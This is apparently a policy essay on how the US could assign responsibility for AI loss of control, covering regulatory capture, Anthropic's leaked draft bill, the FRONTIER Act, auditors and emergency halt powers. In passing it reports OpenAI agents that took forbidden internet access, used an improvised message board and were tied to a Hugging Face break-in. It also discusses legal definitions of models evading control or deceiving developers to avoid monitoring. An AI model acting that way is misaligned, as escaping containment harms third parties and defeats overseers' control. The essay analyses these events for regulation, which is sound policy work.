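This suggests that false alarms are rarer than critics claim, but it doesn't show how common they are, because critics chose the cases and the researchers had to use their own judgment to classify them. Most of the cases also involved chemicals and other products that scientists could study for decades while people used them. Among the six bodies, Y2K is the only case with a serious argument that early action prevented a catastrophe, and even that is disputed. The precedents are much better evidence that a government can create a responsible office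 early, at modest cost, than that the office will prevent the disaster.

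## Would an early regulator be captured?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power while regulating it, is a common example. A captured AI office could protect the biggest developers from competitors, or assure the public that a dangerous system was safe. If capture is likely, the country may be better off without such an office.

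In the classic account, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation because a government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping competitors out. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few companies but costs millions of customers only a little each, so only the companies organize. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

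Stigler's theory makes it tempting to call any rule that a company likes a case of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked for more proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In their view, someone who alleges capture should show that:

1. the public interest required one policy, on a reasonable account of that interest;
2. the actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
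3. the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about.

They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Only strong capture is a reason not to have a regulator. They point out that companies often use their influence to weaken rules, whereas Stigler expected companies to turn rules against their competitors.

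### How AI companies could influence a regulator

**Expertise and data.** *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the developers. Even independent evaluators get limited access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them the kind of access employees have, but the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given less in practice, partly to protect their trade secrets.

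Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, went to work for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that White House officials complained about her hiring and that of other former Biden staff. Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans. People commonly move from AI companies to government too, and the Commerce Department nearly put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of CAISI in April.

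Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Meta put $65 million into politics before the midterms and later took back $25 million, according to a reporter's post quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

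**Drafting.** Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting in the autumn on a Senate safety bill the public had not seen. In October, Punchbowl's sources said disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold, according to the market news service Newsquawk. That is a lot of influence for one company, but without knowing what the disagreements were, we can't tell whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

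The best evidence on how insiders see these channels is a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, who interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen said that the industry influences policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

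These 17 interviews are a small sample, and they show what experts believed. They don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the United States had no AI regulator to capture. But they suggest that the usual worry, that a regulator will shield incumbents from start-ups, is not the main one among people who follow AI policy. Companies can also get weak regulation, or none, without a regulator, so waiting doesn't protect the public from their influence.

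### Does starting early make capture more likely?

An early regulator would have few experts outside the AI companies to hire or consult, so it would probably rely on those companies for its first standards. Such standards can last for decades, as the ones OSHA borrowed from industry did.

A regulator may also grow closer to its industry as it ages. In 1892 a railroad president wanted Congress to abolish the five-year-old Interstate Commerce Commission. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised him to leave it alone. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. He was only partly right, because Congress strengthened the commission in 1906 and railroads later complained bitterly about the rates it set.

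Dean Ball, who has proposed private oversight of AI developers, also warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that organized groups whose income is threatened by AI could capture a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, for example, could use it to keep AI out of their professions. This is a good argument against an agency that regulates every use of AI, but these groups would gain little from capturing an office that handles only loss of control.

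The main reason to expect less capture if the regulator starts early is that the industry is getting richer. Anthropic's stock market debut this autumn valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and AI companies' lobbying has grown with their value. Rules are easier to impose on an industry before it can afford to fight them. Companies also tend to do best on issues that few voters follow, and AI is an election issue now but may not be in 2030.

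The companies are also currently divided. In the spring, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters with 100 or more casualties or over $1 billion in property damage, while Anthropic backed a competing bill (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later split with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). Companies that disagree can't easily capture a regulator together, and each has a reason to tell officials when another is misleading them.

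Naming a regulator early would probably make it easier for companies to shape its technical standards and harder for them to block its powers. The regulator would avoid some of the companies' influence over the standards if it collected incident reports and hired its own testers before writing them.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in AI came from David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar. On October 14, 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a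 White House Target*). A month earlier, Anthropic (2025) had endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, a provision Anthropic had supported. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of its competitor OpenAI, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

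By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks showed that Anthropic pushed for regulation, which nobody denies, but not that the result served Anthropic at the public's expense. The claim about start-ups is particularly weak, given the exemption.

His argument would be stronger if it were about large competitors. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so SB 53 required little new work from it, while companies that had done less had to catch up. But a good safety rule also makes careless companies catch up with careful ones, so a rule that happens to help one company is capture only if it also requires the wrong things.

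Commercial motives also don't rule out sincere fear. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that dismissing safety talk as merely a sales tactic is convenient for people who want AI to go faster.

Some people who want regulation share Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down, his own company, Anthropic, was winning the race. Sacks concluded that states should stop regulating, while Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is therefore not in itself an argument against a regulator.

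### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff. This time critics accused the company of wanting rules too weak to stop it, nearly the opposite of the earlier accusation.

Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model to be halted only for an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.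 The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found further problems in the text:

- Evaluators could certify themselves.
- The court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
- It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model running.
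- State courts would lose their power to suspend a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin thought this made dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.
- The department could never write standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier law, complained that the draft was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June. The company had said then that Congress should not override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as that framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Sacks objected instead that the draft's definition of a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news article.

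Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi reproduces. He said it was a discussion text for a few offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said the threshold came from California law and would not limit companies' liability, and that a court should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model because that power is substantial. He also said the draft went further than some earlier proposals, because it would let a court halt a model used only inside a company and would require companies to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to report the July breach, but the government probably couldn't have obtained an order to stop the model.

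The point about California is weaker than it sounds, because California uses the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion mainly to define which risks a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to limit when the government may act. This difference matters a great deal for loss of control, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to persuade a sceptical judge that one is imminent.

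Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made the most balanced comparison with the FRONTIER Act. His comments appear in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Provision | Which bill is stronger, according to Bullock |
|---|---|
| Power to write rules | FRONTIER Act; the draft has almost none |
| Emergency shutdown | FRONTIER Act |
| Government licences for auditors | FRONTIER Act; the draft has none |
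| Auditors who work with a company continuously | Anthropic's draft |
| Auditors' access to information | Anthropic's draft, though he sees constitutional problems |

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but thought that, after the summer's incidents, new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act. He warned that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He also suggested that someone who distrusted the president might sensibly want weaker rulemaking and shutdown powers, because those powers are the easiest to abuse.

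The draft is good evidence that a company will try to write the rules that govern it, and that those rules can favour it even when it sincerely worries about AI. But Congress hasn't passed the bill, so no policy has been captured. Anthropic also retreated, promising within days to rewrite the section on state law and reconsider the threshold, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

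On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a much stronger law. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law would let the government block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release, and government agencies or licensed third parties would do the tests. States could go further in most areas. An essay is easier to write than a bill, so the real test of Anthropic's position will be the next text its lobbyists hand out. Still, the company changed its position in six weeks because somebody leaked the draft, which is a good reason for Congress to publish the drafts companies send it.

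### Could a president use the office against a company?

A president could also capture a regulator, using it to punish a company he dislikes or to pressure one with threats. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. It wanted to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused those limits. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk," and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were likely unlawful and agreeing with Anthropic that they were retaliation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In June, export controls took Anthropic's best models offline. Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) notes that a court had struck down the Pentagon's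 blacklisting by early September.

An administration willing to do this with procurement rules would probably also do it with a power to shut down models. A company that needed the Commerce Secretary's permission to release each model might hesitate to criticize the president.

The administration did all this with existing powers and no AI regulator, so refusing to create one does little to protect companies. A court that could review the government's reasons helped Anthropic in the spring. The company had little such protection in June, and that suspension ended when the administration chose to lift it.

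This makes the court order the most defensible part of Anthropic's draft. But it would not prevent a repeat of what happened in June if Cimino is right that the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers alone. It would also be slow in an emergency. Zvi would rather have the government halt a model at once and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. An order that expired after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it would let the government act quickly and limit how long a president could misuse it.

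Congress has traditionally protected agencies from presidents by giving them several commissioners whom the president can't fire without cause. That protection has become less reliable. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission despite such a rule. An office that can only collect reports is also safer from presidential capture, because a president gains little by controlling it, although he could still leak a company's reports or bury those of a company he favours.

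### Safeguards and their records

**Promotion should be separate from regulation.** After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission. Clayton has cited aviation as a case where the government pursued promotion and safety together, but Congress decided that one safety agency shouldn't do both. The agency stayed close to industry after the change. It let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Separation removes one conflict of interest, but the regulator still depends on the company's engineers. It would still be worth doing for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, because the department also promotes industry.

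**Congress should fund the regulator through a levy.** A levy frees the regulator from annual budget fights, but it can make it depend on the companies that pay. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, was funded by their fees, and some lenders could choose their regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which provided 12 to 15% of the office's revenue, failed the next year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its budget from fees, but nuclear plants can't choose another regulator. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, with Congress setting the formula. If five companies split $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million.

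The evidence for restricting regulators' moves into industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban would also make it harder to recruit for jobs that already pay far less than the industry does. A short paid break before officials can join a company they oversaw seems better than a long ban.

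The strongest evidence for checking auditors' work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and AI safety is much harder to measure than pollution, but the results are a good argument against letting AI developers choose their own evaluators.

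A body that checks auditors also needs oversight. Congress created one for accounting firms in 2002, after the Enron scandal. KPMG later hired some of its staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the body planned to inspect. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Another problem is that AI evaluators know one another. The field is small, and many of its members share funders, friends and former employers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, exaggerates when it claims that Anthropic and its associates control the whole network of safety groups that would do the audits. METR, for example, publicly doubted Anthropic's judgment about whether its models had crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. Licensing rules that require auditors to disclose these shared ties would help, as would assigning auditors at random.

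**Letting states enforce the law could guard against capture.** Congress allowed state attorneys general to enforce the consumer finance law of 2010. In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under new leadership, dropped a case against Capital One over its savings accounts, and in May New York's attorney general sued the bank. In 2004, by contrast, a federal regulator exempted national banks from many state laws on abusive lending. Research by Lei Ding and colleagues linked the exemption to more defaults on some kinds of mortgage.

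State enforcement is the only one of these safeguards that protects against capture by both companies and presidents, because neither can easily control every state. But a company could face many prosecutors who interpret the same law differently. Congress could limit that by writing one set of duties and letting states sue only if the federal office had not acted within a fixed period.

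## What is the least the US could do to assign responsibility?

An office that only collects reports gives companies and presidents little to capture, but it may also achieve little. Congress and the president have at least eight options, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Leave existing law as it is.
2. Name a lead official by presidential order.
3. Write CAISI into statute.
4. Require companies to report incidents to one office.
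5. Create an office that writes rules and licenses auditors.
6. Give an official emergency power to halt a model.
7. Create an independent agency that licenses developers.
8. Forbid the most advanced development until an agency exists.

Congress doesn't have to take these in order. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would create a power to shut systems down but wouldn't set up any auditors. Two separate proposals are called the SAFE AI Act, one from Senator Mark Warner and one that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November.

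### Acting without Congress

If the federal government changes nothing, responsibility will remain divided among several offices. State offices in California and soon New York take some incident reports, the Commerce Department can use export controls, and prosecutors can pursue people who misuse AI, but no one is required to coordinate these efforts.

A president could assign responsibility in a day with an executive order that names one official, requires every agency to tell that official what it learns about AI systems escaping control, and sets a date for a public report. President Reagan did something similar for private rocket launches in 1984, months before Congress acted. Jay Clayton is the closest to such an official now, but the task force he chairs mostly studies and recommends.

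An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't impose a new duty on anyone else unless a statute already allows it, as Trump found when he tried to stop states from regulating AI. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the next year.

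The president who issues an executive order, or any later president, can also revoke it at any time, so an order is better for trying out the idea than for keeping it going.

### Writing CAISI into statute

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have given CAISI the formal authorization it lacks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have given the center about ten times its current budget.

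Under the draft, CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and evaluate models, but it would also license the auditors that large developers had to hire, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Companies that now volunteer their models for testing might become more guarded if CAISI could take away their auditor's license. The July bill that grew out of the draft avoids this by giving the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That leaves CAISI free to work as a laboratory, but without a statute unless Congress passes Obernolte's separate bill.

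A statute could require CAISI to publish its evaluations, so officials who wanted to stop publication would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. It would not let CAISI examine a model if the developer refused.

### What companies would have to report

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), though some accounts give June, when the draft came out. The bill depends on two definitions (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

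A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
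- evade the control of its developer or user.

A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report. The bill lists four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

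Only the second of these requires harm. This is a big improvement on California's law, under which a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. But the bill never defines "loss of control."

That omission would have mattered last summer. Developers have 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 23, two days after it told the public. The government would have learned nothing from that report in time. But in late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. A report on those events would have been due about six weeks before the attack, but only if they counted as a loss of control.

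Congress could settle this by using the definition that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, which covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. The May events would probably meet that definition. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, has also asked for language on containment. As introduced, the bill requires developers to protect their weights and respond to incidents, but it sets no specific standard for keeping agents inside a test environment.

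Under a smaller provision, large developers would have to send the government a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which caused most of the July trouble. Under another, members of the public could also report incidents, but the Under Secretary would have to review only the developers' reports. Hugging Face could have filed a report as a victim, but no official would have had to review it. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, so someone besides the Under Secretary could read them.

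The table compares what the main proposals do before anyone is hurt.

| Provision | Source | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ability to shut a system down | AI Kill Switch Act | All the time |
| Publish a safety framework and undergo audits | FRONTIER Act | All the time, including for internal models |
| Let the NSA examine a model | American AI Security Act | Before release |
| Report a loss of control | FRONTIER Act | After an escape, harmful or not |
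| Report a loss of control | California law | After an escape that kills or injures someone |
| Suspend a model | FRONTIER Act | When the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Compensate victims | Liability law | After harm |

### Rules and licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act puts developers into three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
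|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed auditor for continuous assessment |

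To register, a company only has to list its addresses, its main owners and a person who will answer the government's questions. But a large developer that didn't register could not lawfully develop or run a frontier model.

The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed auditors have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do reliably. An auditor could describe weak safeguards without that estimate, and Congress might do better to ask auditors only for such descriptions.

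Auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person could prove willful misconduct. This is presumably because few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The main penalty for a careless auditor would then be losing its license.

The bill doesn't clearly oblige a company to do what its auditor recommends. The company has 14 days to say what it has done or intends to do, the auditor says whether that is adequate, and the government receives both responses. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-auditor model, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." Fathom has an interest in the auditing part succeeding, but its criticism fits the text, which requires mostly written responses between an auditor's complaint and a government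 order to stop.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower them. This would keep an ambitious official from extending the rules to small companies. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

### Emergency power to halt a model

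The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgment that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts.
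2. The company may ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a written finding. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who defied one willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days.

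These limits are better than anything Anthropic had in June, when export controls took its best models offline. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would run the hearing. Courts could not review an order until it became final, except on constitutional questions. A company could therefore wait up to 45 days to see a judge, more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were offline. Anthropic's own draft bill would instead require a judge's approval before anything stops.

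The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president might still try to avoid the hearing by claiming a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign buyer.

The threshold is unclear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this definition requires the Secretary to show only that a foreseeable and material risk exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. Fathom evidently reads it as requiring a catastrophe to be close, and a judge might too, but the Secretary would act long before any judge decided. People who fear a weak law and people who fear an abusive Secretary both have a reason to want the definition rewritten.

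Lieu's bill gives a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends. Its most useful clause may be the duty to keep the ability to shut a system down, since that ability has to exist before an emergency. That duty would not have helped OpenAI much in July, when the company could have stopped its agents but didn't know it needed to. The bill also exempts structured tests, so it would not have covered that breach.

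In his November 30 essay, Amodei raised the possibility of a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Officials wouldn't need an emergency or a finding about a particular model to apply this fixed delay, so they couldn't easily use it to punish one company. It would also delay safe models as long as dangerous ones.

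### Licenses and bans

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, comes close to licensing without creating an agency. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review a model before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model without the NSA's recommendations, MeriTalk reports. That clause answers the fear of endless delay well, but an understaffed reviewer would end up approving models by default. The review covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a model whose only fault was a tendency to ignore its instructions might pass.

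Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed full licensing. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework and not yet a bill. Congress would have to authorize every AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter the smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need renewal every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to show in an isolated government facility that the system was safe.

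Much of the framework has little to do with loss of control. It would force companies to choose between owning AI systems and owning the infrastructure they run on, keep them out of search and social media, and require union representatives on their boards. That is far more than the US needs to do to make someone responsible for escaped agents. The framework also doesn't define "AI company," and having Congress vote on individual companies would invite the lobbying that people worried about regulatory capture fear.

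The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar goes furthest. Casar wants to permanently outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". A milder version would forbid developing such AI only until a competent agency could judge whether it was safe. Either version would immediately need an office to test whether a system met the definition of superintelligence, because otherwise the ban would rely on developers to report that their own models were illegal.

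### Comparing the options

The times and costs in this table are rough estimates, and the last column is a judgment.

| Option | Time until it works | Cost | How easy to undo | What the government learns | Evidence it fairly requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Already works, in part | Nothing new | Nothing to undo | What companies and states choose to share | None |
| Lead official by order | Days or weeks | Almost nothing | Very easy | A little | A plausible argument |
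| CAISI in statute | Months after the law passes | Up to $100 million a year | Fairly easy, by cutting its money | Test results on models that companies volunteer | Worrying behavior in tests |
| Incident reports to one office | About six months after the law passes | A small office and some company staff time | Fairly easy | Near misses, including ones nobody outside noticed | Worrying behavior in tests |
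| Rules and licensed auditors | Three to six years | Probably millions of dollars a year per company | Hard, once companies and auditors depend on it | How good the safeguards are | Repeated unauthorized action on real systems |
| Emergency power | At once on paper, later in practice | Little until someone uses it, then possibly billions | Orders expire, but the power needs a repeal | Little | To create it, unauthorized action on real systems; to use it, strong evidence about one model |
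| Licensing agency | Five years or more | Delay for every model | Very hard | Nearly everything | Serious harm, or proof that models can resist people trying to stop them |
| Ban on advanced development | At once | Everything the banned systems would have been worth | Easy to lift, but the lost time is gone | Less, because nobody builds the systems | Strong evidence that catastrophe is likely and lighter measures would fail |

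In the last column, measures that cost more or are harder to undo require more evidence. By this standard, the incidents of 2026 justify creating everything in the table down to an emergency power, but not a licensing agency or a ban.

People who think the first serious harm could be irreversible will reject the threshold for licensing, since it might mean waiting for the disaster. Their objection is fair, and the table doesn't resolve it. They should care most about proof that a model can resist people trying to stop it, because researchers could find that in a test before anyone died. Skeptics might object that incident reports are only a first step toward licenses. The best protection against that is to require a separate vote in Congress for each step.

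Incident reports also give more information per dollar than anything else in the table, provided that companies look for incidents. Emergency power gives almost no information, and it works badly without the other measures, because a Secretary with no testers and no incident reports would have to rely on the company's word, a rival's complaint or news coverage.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

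A sunset clause ends a law, a power or an agency on a set date unless Congress renews it. If an early regulator had one, its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its critics having to win a vote to remove it.

Sunset clauses have worked. Congress created independent counsels in 1978 to investigate senior officials, both parties came to regret it, and the law expired in 1999. But sunset clauses can also end programs that almost everyone wants. The government's power to inspect chemical plants' defenses against terrorists expired in July 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote on an extension the House had just passed 409 to 1.

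One section of the June draft would have renewed a law affected by this problem, the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust rules. Political objections to CISA had helped to hold up a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The power to halt a model is the best candidate to expire, because a mistake with it does the most damage. The FRONTIER Act already puts short time limits on each order, but not on the power itself. Incident reporting is a bad candidate, because a record that stops after three years can't show a trend, and a company that disliked reporting might comply as little as possible until the requirement ended.

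The bill relies on scheduled reviews. The Under Secretary would have to reconsider the rules on safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. GAO would report each year on whether there were enough licensed auditors and whether they were independent of the industry. From 2028, Congress would get an annual summary of incidents with the names removed. These reviews are easy to ignore because nothing happens if nobody acts on them. Congress could also let the emergency power expire after, say, five years and require GAO to publish its assessment a year earlier.

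### Should federal law replace state law?

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Since then the proposals have become steadily narrower:

- The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years.
- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It has no expiry date.
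- Trahan's November 19 summary would override only the state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This is known as a federal floor.

The full text of the November revision is not public. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Supporters of preemption want companies to face one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, said the country should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws." Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Some critics became more favorable after the sponsors narrowed the preemption.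 Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the July bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

Timing may be a bigger problem than scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that if Congress displaces state law before the federal duties exist, neither will apply for a time. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has this flaw because its preemption section has no start date and would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened at the end of March 2027, New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, would be displaced after three months. The federal channel for incident reports would not be due until late September, and companies would not have to publish safety frameworks until March 2028.

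States could argue that "new" obligations don't include those in laws they have already passed. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress could avoid the argument by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty is in force.

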